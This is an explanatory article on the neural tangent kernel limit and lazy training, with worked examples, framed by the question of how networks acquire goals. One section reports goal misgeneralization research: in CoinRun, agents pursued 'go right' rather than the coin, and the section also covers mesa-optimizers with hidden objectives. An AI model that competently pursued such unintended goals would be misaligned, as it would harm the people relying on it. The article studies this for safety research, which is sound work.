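# The neural tangent kernel limit and how neural networks acquire goals

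## Networks, kernels and what it means for a network to have a goal

The neural tangent kernel limit, or NTK limit, describes how a neural network trains when its layers are infinitely wide. In that limit, training gives the same predictions as kernel regression, an older and much simpler way of fitting data, and the kernel doesn't change during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) credits the result to Arthur Jacot and colleagues, who proved it in 2018. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the theory that grew from it one of the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalize.

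The NTK limit bears on AI safety because a network acquires whatever goals it has through training, and nobody can yet say in general which goals a given training process will produce. The limit seems a natural starting point because it makes training mathematically solvable, but it does so by keeping the network's internal representations fixed, and many researchers expect goals to form in those representations.

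### What training changes in a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A very small one takes a single number x and computes

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x + b₂)

Each max(0, …) term is a neuron. The two neurons form the hidden layer, and a second layer adds their values, weighted by a₁ and a₂. The network's width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, which is two here and often thousands in practice. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in a hidden layer, responds to.

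Training needs example inputs with known answers (labels), a loss that measures how far the outputs fall from the labels, and a rule for changing the parameters. The usual rule, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The parameters start at random values, partly because two neurons that began with identical parameters would receive identical updates and keep computing the same thing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers can record all of these quantities. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the interactions.

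To work through one training step, suppose the random draw gives w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = a₂ = 0.5 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. The first neuron then responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. For a single training example with input 2 and label 3, the network outputs 0.5 · 2 = 1, which is 2 too low. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, raises a₁ to 0.9, w₁ to 1.2 and b₁ to 0.1, which increases the output at 2 to 2.25. The second neuron's value is zero at this input, so its parameters do not change.

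The change in a₁ gave an existing feature more weight in the output. The changes in w₁ and b₁ altered the feature itself, which now rises more steeply and becomes active at an input slightly below zero. The correction also spread to an unlabeled input, raising the output at 1 from 0.5 to 1.17, while the output at −1, also unlabeled, stayed at 0.5. A trained network's outputs on new inputs result from this spreading, repeated over many examples and steps.

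### Kernel regression

A kernel puts the spreading into a formula. It is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs and so fixes how a label on one affects the prediction on the other. Kernel regression gives each training input a coefficient, chooses the coefficients so that the predictions at the training inputs equal their labels, and predicts for a new input by adding up the coefficients, each multiplied by the similarity between the new input and that training input. In one line,

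f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

where X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels, K(X, X) for the table of similarities among the training inputs and K(x, X) for the similarities between the new input and each of them.

Take three training inputs, 0, 1 and 2, with the labels 1, 2 and 4. Let the similarity of two inputs be 1 when they coincide and fall in a straight line to 0 when they lie two or more apart, so that neighbours one apart have similarity 0.5. The coefficients that reproduce the labels are 1.5, −1 and 4.5. At the input 1, for instance, they give 0.5 · 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 · 4.5 = 2, as they should. Multiplying the first two factors of the formula gives the weight of each label in each prediction:

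| New input | Similarity to 0, 1 and 2 | Weight on the three labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.25, −0.5, 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

So each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explanatory post from a 2022 alignment research programme, describes it as a weighted average of the labels of nearby points. This is a reasonable first approximation, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. For the prediction at input 3, the middle label, at 1, has a negative weight because a higher label there accounts for more of the label at 2 and leaves less to carry over to 3.

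The weights do not depend on the labels, so raising the third label from 4 to 5 raises the prediction at 3 by exactly 0.75, whatever the other labels are. Many curves pass through the same three points, and the kernel, which is fixed before any labels are known, therefore determines which one kernel regression produces.

Kernel regression can also be described as fitting a linear combination of fixed features to the labels, where the kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their feature lists. In the small network, this amounts to training a₁ and a₂ while w₁ and b₁ keep their random initial values, so training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output.

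### Two senses of "goal"

A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system steers towards in a range of situations, including ones absent from training. An observer can look for one without examining the system's internals. A represented goal is an internal variable that stands for an outcome and that later computation uses to choose actions. Finding one requires examining the internals and, ideally, changing the variable to see whether the actions change with it.

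A common way to make the behavioural sense precise, due to MacDermott and colleagues, is to count a system as directed at an outcome to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that outcome predicts its choices well. By this measure, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese is directed at the cheese, while one that wanders at random is not. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it walks, random wandering becomes indistinguishable from optimal pursuit of the black hole. They also ask how an observer could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stave off hunger. These objections count against the idea that every system has one true goal. They have less force against comparing two stated candidate goals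 in a setting where the two predict different behaviour, which is how most of the experiments work.

There is also evidence that behavioural goals can be more than a convenient description. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given shape and colour, and then trained some of them on a second object. It then tested which object each agent reached first when offered a pair. The training did not require these choices to be consistent, yet a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The mazes are simple, but an agent whose preferences fit on one scale is steering towards something in a sense that a collection of reflexes need not be.

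The nearest evidence for represented goals comes from editing experiments. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers studied an agent that pushes boxes to targets. They located what looked like a plan in its internal state and altered it, and the agent then carried out the altered plan, even though the new route was longer. A plan is not yet a goal, since it represents the route more than the outcome, but a claim about a represented goal has to pass this sort of test. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) set a similar standard for goal-directed planning, which requires a system to consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They left open how far the networks of their time met this standard.

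The best-known concept is narrower still. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. A designer optimized the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it has no mesa-objective.

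A mesa-objective is thus a represented goal that guides a search. A network could represent a goal without searching. For example, an agent might store the location of a target square and have a learned reflex for turning towards whatever square is stored. Overwriting the stored location would make it walk somewhere else, so the goal is represented, but the agent never compares two plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to make behaviour outside training more coherent, because the system computes each action afresh from the objective. They concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such coherence.

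They also define a behavioural objective, roughly the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's actions, which corresponds closely to the behavioural goal. Every system trivially has a behavioural objective (the bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap), which is why the definition of a behavioural goal requires steering across new situations.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration that training can teach an agent the wrong behavioural goal uses a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can train on a practically unlimited number of them and has to learn to play instead of memorizing a sequence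 of moves.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that rewarded actions become more likely. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions in training, and the agents learned the second. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah proposed and they adopted in place of "objective robustness failure". It occurs when an agent behaves correctly in training but competently pursues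 an unintended outcome in new situations. An agent that falls into the lava when the coin moves has failed in a different and usually less worrying way, because it is no longer competent.

How often such an agent collects the coin is a poor guide to its goal, because an agent running right will bump into many coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it. Most of the paper promotes a proprietary method from the first author's company, and its scoring differs from that of the original experiment, but the comparison with the crude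 policy does not depend on the method. The original data are a little less stark, because even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

"Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the first test equally well as descriptions of what the agents learned. This is the granularity problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise, and here an experiment could settle it. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, as "go right" predicts. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave estimates that peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of one network, trained together on the same rewards, had learned different proxies for the coin. Neither finding shows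 that the network represents a goal. The critic's estimate is an internal quantity that tracks an outcome, but the agent does not use it to choose actions, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and it fell further with more randomization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

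Two per cent is not a general threshold, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one in three maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Their explanation is that an agent with the wrong goal loses reward only on the distinguishing levels, and if these are rare enough, the loss is smaller than the imprecision of training, so training does not correct the goal.

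When the training data are consistent with more than one goal, something else determines which goal a network learns, and the result varies. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young's agents, also convolutional networks in mazes, mostly followed shape over colour.

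### Two claims about the limit

The NTK limit may miss something about goals in the narrow sense that it contains no process by which represented goals form. A represented goal needs an internal variable that stands for an outcome, and ordinary networks appear to acquire such variables through training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues read the state of a board game out of a network that predicted legal moves, and changed the predictions by editing that internal board. The same reading method failed on a randomly initialized network. Since hidden layers in the NTK limit effectively stay at their random starting point, this suggests that they would lack such variables too, though an infinitely wide random layer differs from a finite one.

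The narrower claim does not imply the wider one, that the limit cannot predict behavioural goals. A fixed kernel assigns an output to every input, including a CoinRun screen with the coin halfway along. In principle, a kernel could therefore favour running past the coin without any internal variable that represents the right-hand end of the level. Applying this argument to reinforcement learning takes some care, because reinforcement learning is not regression on a fixed set of labels.

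Commenters on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* disagreed on this point. One objected that real networks develop neurons that respond to useful features, such as dogs' noses, and that the kernel limit has no such neurons. Another replied that a theory that correctly predicted a network's behaviour on new inputs would be useful even if it didn't describe individual neurons. Both can be correct. The narrower claim depends on what happens inside the hidden layers during training, and the wider one on whether a fixed kernel, given the same ambiguous data, picks the outcome that trained networks go on to pursue.

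## How an infinitely wide network becomes a fixed kernel

A fixed kernel can predict what a network learns to pursue only if training closely resembles kernel regression. Replacing a network of any width with a linear approximation in its parameters turns training into kernel regression. The approximation improves as the network gets wider, and its error vanishes at infinite width.

### The linearized network

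Write θ for the list of all the parameters and θ₀ for their random initial values. The gradient g(x) is a list with one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the output at input x would change if that parameter alone increased. The linearized network is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + g₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀(x) and g₀(x) are the output and the gradient before training, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input, because g₀(x) can be nonlinear in x. The entries of g₀(x) don't change during training, so they act as fixed features. Training only a₁ and a₂ in the two-neuron network gave one such feature per neuron, and linearization adds another for every hidden weight and bias.

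Training the linearized network is therefore kernel regression, and its kernel, the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, is the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

In the two-neuron network, only the first neuron is active at input 2, and the slopes of the output with respect to a₁, w₁ and b₁ are 2, 1 and 0.5. At input 1 they are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The kernel is the sum of the products of matching slopes, so Θ(2, 2) = 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25 and Θ(2, 1) = 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. At input −1 only the second neuron is active, so the gradients at 2 and −1 have no non-zero entries in common and Θ(2, −1) = 0.

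Multiplying the kernel by the step size of 0.1 and the error of 2 gives predicted output increases of 1.05 at input 2, 0.55 at input 1 and 0 at input −1. The actual increases were 1.25, 0.67 and 0. The kernel correctly predicts which outputs change but underestimates how much, because a₁ and the neuron it multiplies both grew, and the linear approximation leaves out the product of the two increases (0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 at input 2). The kernel also changed during the step. Recomputed from the new parameters, Θ(2, 2) is 10.3, almost double its earlier value. A kernel that nearly doubles in one step can't predict a whole training run, so this method works for a full run only if greater width keeps the kernel nearly constant.

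### The training equation

Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss, and let the steps of gradient descent become very small, so that the parameters move continuously. This idealization is called gradient flow. If time t counts the number of steps multiplied by the step size, each parameter moves at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training inputs and their labels. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate g(x) · dθ/dt, which gives

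df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The error on each training input changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel between x and that input. This equation is exact for a network of any width, but it is hard to solve because the kernel Θₜ depends on the parameters, which change during training.

With a constant kernel, the difficulty disappears. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, emphasize that the loss is a complicated function of the parameters but a simple bowl when viewed as a function of the outputs. Let r be the list of errors on the training inputs and Θ the table of kernel values among them. Then

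dr/dt = −Θ r, so r(t) = e^(−Θt) r(0)

The exponential of a table is easiest to understand through the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training inputs that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns. Under a constant kernel, each pattern shrinks independently in proportion to e^(−λt), so it halves every 0.69/λ units of time.

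Suppose two training inputs have the labels 3 and 1, each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the network's outputs start at zero. One eigenvector of the kernel has equal values on both inputs and an eigenvalue of 1.5. The other has opposite values and an eigenvalue of 0.5. The labels consist of a shared level of 2, plus 1 on the first input and minus 1 on the second. Training fits the shared level faster because its eigenvalue is larger. By time 2, it has fitted 95% of the shared level but only 63% of the difference, and the outputs are 2.53 and 1.27.

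Each eigenvector extends to an eigenfunction, which is also defined on inputs outside the training set. Its value at input x is (1/λ) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) vᵢ, where λ is the eigenvalue and vᵢ is the eigenvector's value at training input i. As the network fits a pattern on the training inputs, it adds the matching eigenfunction everywhere else at the same rate. The eigenvalues therefore set the order in which a network with a constant kernel learns. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* notes that the smallest eigenvalue determines how long the whole fit takes.

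Jacot and colleagues tested this on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction was almost constant, so the theory predicts that a network learns the overall level of the labels about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenfunction. In the infinite-width limit, the output should move to this target in a straight line, and the wider networks deviated less from that line. Narrower networks converged faster than predicted. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this happened because the narrower networks' kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger step size. The two-neuron network's kernel grew in the same way.

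The eigenfunctions depend on the kernel and the training inputs but not on the labels. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* plots them for inputs spread evenly over an interval, and all but the first few look like sine waves. A commenter on the post traced this to symmetry, since shifting every input by the same amount leaves their similarities unchanged. For many common kernels, slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so training fits smooth trends first. Jacot and colleagues give this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits patterns with small eigenvalues, which they describe as typically noisier. But a small eigenvalue only means that the kernel fits a pattern slowly, and the pattern may not be noise.

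### What the trained network predicts

If every eigenvalue is positive, all training errors eventually reach zero, and the output at any input x settles at

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · (Y − f₀(X))

This is the kernel regression formula, applied to the gap between the labels and the network's initial outputs, with the initial output at x added back. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, but every update is a combination of gradients at the training inputs, so the linearized network ends at the one closest to its initial parameters.

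If a network's output starts at zero everywhere, its predictions after training are exactly those of kernel regression. Otherwise, they also depend on the random initialization. In the standard set-up, the initial output is zero only when averaged over initializations, so the average prediction is still that of kernel regression, but individual networks deviate from it on new inputs. A reply in the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* misses this distinction and drops the initial output on the ground that it is zero at infinite width. Because of these deviations, two infinitely wide networks with the same kernel and training data can give different predictions for a new input. Where the average prediction is close to a tie between two actions, the initialization could determine which one the network scores higher.

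To test this predicted spread, Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. At both widths, the average and spread of the outputs were close to the theory's predictions.

### Why the kernel stays constant

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = n^(−1/2) · Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢx)

The function s is the nonlinearity, such as ReLU, max(0, ·). The weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Initially, the n terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is of order √n, and the factor n^(−1/2) brings the output to order 1.

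The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is n^(−1/2) s(wᵢx), and with respect to wᵢ it is n^(−1/2) aᵢ s′(wᵢx) x, where s′ is the derivative of s. Both are of order n^(−1/2). If the error and the step size are of order 1, one step of gradient descent moves each weight by order n^(−1/2). Each neuron then changes the output by the derivative times the change in the weight, which is of order 1/n.

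These small effects do not cancel as the initial terms did. Gradient descent moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the error, so on the training input every neuron pushes the output the same way. Then n contributions of order 1/n add up to a change of order 1. The orders of magnitude are:

| Width n | Change in each weight | Effect of each neuron on the output | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
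| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

For this network, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ s(wᵢx) s(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² s′(wᵢx) s′(wᵢx′) x x′ ]

which is an average over neurons. An average of many independent draws settles at its expected value, so very wide networks have almost the same kernel whichever random weights they start with. The same formula explains why training leaves the kernel alone. If every weight moves by order n^(−1/2), each term in the average moves by about as much, and so the average can't move by more than that order. At a width of a million, the output changes by 1 while the kernel changes by at most about a thousandth.

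The actual change is usually even smaller. To first order, the change in each term has the sign of aᵢ, which is positive for about half the neurons and negative for the rest, so most of it cancels and leaves a change of order 1/n. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images and found that the change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. The difference between a network's initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel shrinks only as n^(−1/2), so in a network of moderate width, random initialization shifts the kernel more than training does. Lee and colleagues also found that a network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

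Each hidden neuron's value also changes only slightly, by order n^(−1/2). Jacot and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive, because people usually assume that hidden layers exist to learn good representations of the data. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers dispute the definition of feature learning but agree that it requires at least a change in the hidden values that an input produces, and in the infinite-width limit those values don't change. This result depends on the factor n^(−1/2) in front of the sum, because with a smaller factor the weights would have to move further to produce the same change in the output.

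### What the two theorems cover

The scaling argument covers only one step, and many small steps could still add up to a large movement. Lee and colleagues prove that they don't in a wide enough network. Their proof works roughly as follows. As long as the kernel stays near its initial value, its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number, so the training error falls at least exponentially. Each update is proportional to the error, so the updates shrink exponentially too, and the weights move only a small total distance. This movement is too small to change the kernel much, so the kernel stays near its initial value, as the argument assumed.

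Jacot and colleagues had already proved the limit under different conditions. Their theorems concern fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, with independent Gaussian initial weights and a finite training set. They let the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. They first proved that the initial kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They then proved that the kernel stays equal to that function throughout any bounded period of training, provided that the total size of the training signal stays bounded. They also proved that when the inputs are distinct points on a unit sphere, the nonlinearity is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer, every eigenvalue of the kernel is positive, so training reaches zero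 error.

Lee and colleagues' theorem applies when all hidden layers widen together, and it covers unlimited training time. It also covers ordinary gradient descent in discrete steps, if the step size stays below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs. Under squared loss, and with λ_min above zero, the outputs of the real and linearized networks differ by at most order n^(−1/2) throughout training, where n is the width. Lee and colleagues also prove this for the usual way of scaling weights, with a step size that shrinks as the width grows.

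Both proofs require a smooth nonlinearity, so neither strictly covers ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Both papers still use ReLU in their experiments. Jacot and colleagues expected that the smoothness condition was unnecessary, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* draws on later work to describe the connection to kernel training for a two-layer ReLU network.

A more important condition is that the amount of training data stays fixed while the width grows. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the gap between a network and its linearization shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples. The width a network needs to be close to the limit therefore depends on how much data it has to fit.

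The second theorem of Jacot and colleagues shows that the kernel stays constant under squared loss and under other training signals, including one that depends on another network, but the closed formula for the final prediction requires squared loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the outputs can keep growing indefinitely. Lee and colleagues found that a network and its linearization could then differ greatly late in training, especially if the network was narrow. Jacot and colleagues also assume a fixed set of inputs, whereas an agent in CoinRun sees different screens as its behaviour changes, so the theorems do not apply directly to the experiments on goal misgeneralization.

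Under these conditions, the approximation can be good for networks of realistic size. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional image classifier with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained its linearization on the same data, and the two had similar outputs and accuracy throughout training. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in this regime. They also cited evidence against a general match, in which convolutional networks without pooling (a step that summarizes neighbouring values) had outperformed their infinitely wide counterparts.

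### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For ReLU, the average over neurons has an exact value at infinite width. Let the inputs be lists of numbers, let φ be the angle between x and x′, measured in radians, and let |x| be the length of x. With no biases and weights of variance 1, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = |x| |x′| / 2π · [ sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ ] + |x| |x′| / 2π · (π − φ) cos φ

The first part comes from training the output weights aᵢ, and the second from training the hidden weights wᵢ. Both parts contain (π − φ)/2π because it is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, as corrected in the comments, is twice this one. The factor of two cancels in the kernel regression formula, so it doesn't change the average final prediction.

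For inputs of length 1, the values are:

| Angle | From output weights | From hidden weights | NTK | Prediction if only output weights train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.32 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 | 0.11 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The NTK column also gives the average prediction at each angle for a network trained on a single example with the label 1, because the kernel between an input and itself is 1. The last column gives the corresponding prediction when only the output weights are trained. At 60° from the training input, the prediction is 0.47 when both layers are trained and 0.61 when only the output weights are. At 120° the two predictions have opposite signs.

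These numbers show that training the hidden layer matters in the NTK limit, contrary to some informal accounts that say only the last layer does. The hidden layer contributes half the kernel's value when an input is compared with itself. Training barely moves each hidden value, but the change has the sign of the output weight that multiplies it, so the n tiny changes all move the output in the same direction and add up to an effect of order 1. The effect is easy to overlook because the change in any one neuron is too small to see.

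The same holds for deeper networks. Jacot and colleagues build the kernel one layer at a time:

Θ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ + Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾

Here Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ is the kernel of a network with L layers of weights. Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, the contribution of the added last layer, is the average product of its input neurons' values on the two inputs, plus a constant for the biases. Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ is the average product of those neurons' slopes. The first term is therefore the contribution of all the lower layers, and it is zero only in special cases, such as the right angle in the table.

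### The Gaussian-process limit

Training only the last layer corresponds to an older infinite-width result about untrained networks. Halverson (2024), in *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning*, credits it to Radford Neal and derives it by treating a network with one hidden layer as a sum of n independent random functions, one for each neuron. By the central limit theorem, the network's outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as n goes to infinity. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its covariance, which measures how the outputs at two inputs vary together across random initializations, is the kernel Σ. The "From output weights" column of the table shows Σ for the two-layer ReLU network.

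Suppose training changes only the output weights. The network is exactly linear in these weights, so its tangent kernel is Σ, and the formula for the final prediction holds with Σ in place of Θ. Lee and colleagues show that this case has a Bayesian interpretation. If the distribution of random untrained networks represents prior beliefs about the right function, the distribution of trained networks represents those beliefs after an exact update on the data. Training one random network to convergence is equivalent to drawing one sample from the updated beliefs.

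Training every layer breaks this correspondence. The outputs of infinitely wide networks remain Gaussian across initializations, but their distribution after training is not in general the Bayesian update of any probabilistic model, because the initial outputs vary according to Σ while training spreads corrections according to Θ. Lee and colleagues note a possible exception for networks with no nonlinearity and no biases, where the two kernels are proportional. They also trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training, and the Bayesian prediction based on Σ was similar but noticeably different.

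*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* describes an infinitely wide network as performing Bayesian inference with the NTK as its prior. This is accurate for the average prediction, which equals the Bayesian one for a Gaussian process with covariance Θ, but not for the spread around that average. The Bayesian formula would therefore mispredict how often networks trained from different random starts disagree on a new input.

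## What makes training lazy

Infinite width keeps the kernel constant, and multiplying the model's output by a large number, the output scale α, can keep it nearly constant too. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that essentially any model with adjustable parameters trains with a nearly constant kernel if its output starts near zero and α is large enough. The paper called this lazy training, in which the output changes substantially while the NTK and the hidden representations barely change.

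### Multiplying the output

Even the two-neuron network becomes lazy when α is large. At input 2, its output was 1 and the label was 3. Subtract the initial output from the network, so that it starts at zero, and lower the label to 2, which leaves the error the same. Then multiply the output by α and divide the loss by α². One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 has these effects:

| α | Change in a₁ | Change in the output at 2 | Relative change in the kernel Θ(2, 2) |
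|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | +96% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.07 | +8% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 1.052 | +0.8% |

Each parameter moves only 1/α as far, but α magnifies the effect of that movement on the output. With the loss divided by α², the network therefore learns at about the same speed in every row. The relative change in the kernel depends only on how far the parameters move, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α.

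For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derive a criterion for when this happens:

κ = ‖f₀ − Y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

Here f₀ is the list of initial outputs on the training inputs, Y is the list of labels, and Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. Double bars denote size. Training is lazy when κ is far below 1.

The first factor, ‖f₀ − Y‖, is the distance between the initial outputs and the targets. The second, ‖D²f₀‖, measures how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. The size of the first derivatives, ‖Df₀‖, measures how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters. It is squared because a strong response makes training lazier in two ways. The parameters need to move less, and any given change in the gradients is smaller relative to the gradients themselves. In the two-neuron example, κ is 2 · 2.24 / 5.25, or about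 0.85, when α is 1, and about 0.0085 when α is 100.

Multiplying the output by α multiplies D²f₀ by α and ‖Df₀‖² by α², so κ falls as 1/α if the distance to the labels stays the same. The output therefore has to start near zero, because otherwise α also magnifies the initial output, and the distance grows with α and cancels the fall in κ. Chizat and colleagues point out that a small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

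Larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by eight. If the initial output stays small, the network trains as if α were eight times larger. Changing the initialization for an unrelated reason can therefore make a network lazier by accident.

### The student-teacher experiment

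Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows the difference. They trained a student network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons to match a teacher network with three. The inputs were pairs of numbers, so each neuron's incoming weights could be drawn as an arrow. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and their directions clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Width could not explain the difference because it was the same for both students.

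The original version, by Chizat and colleagues, varied the size of the initial weights instead of α. It used 20 student neurons and 15 training points, and both the lazy and the non-lazy student reached almost zero training loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned the features that generated its labels. The test loss does depend on whether it has. With 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the linearized network's level.

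Chizat and colleagues also found that as they raised α in VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell and then levelled off. They trained a version with eight times as many channels at α = 10 million. Its neurons were active on the same images after training as before, and its test accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training.

Part of this gap comes from slow fitting. The lazy network reached only 61.0% on its own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a poorly conditioned linearized model, meaning that some eigenvalues of its kernel are far smaller than others. They also cite a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. They accept that very wide networks can be lazy, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that regime.

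### Infinite width without laziness

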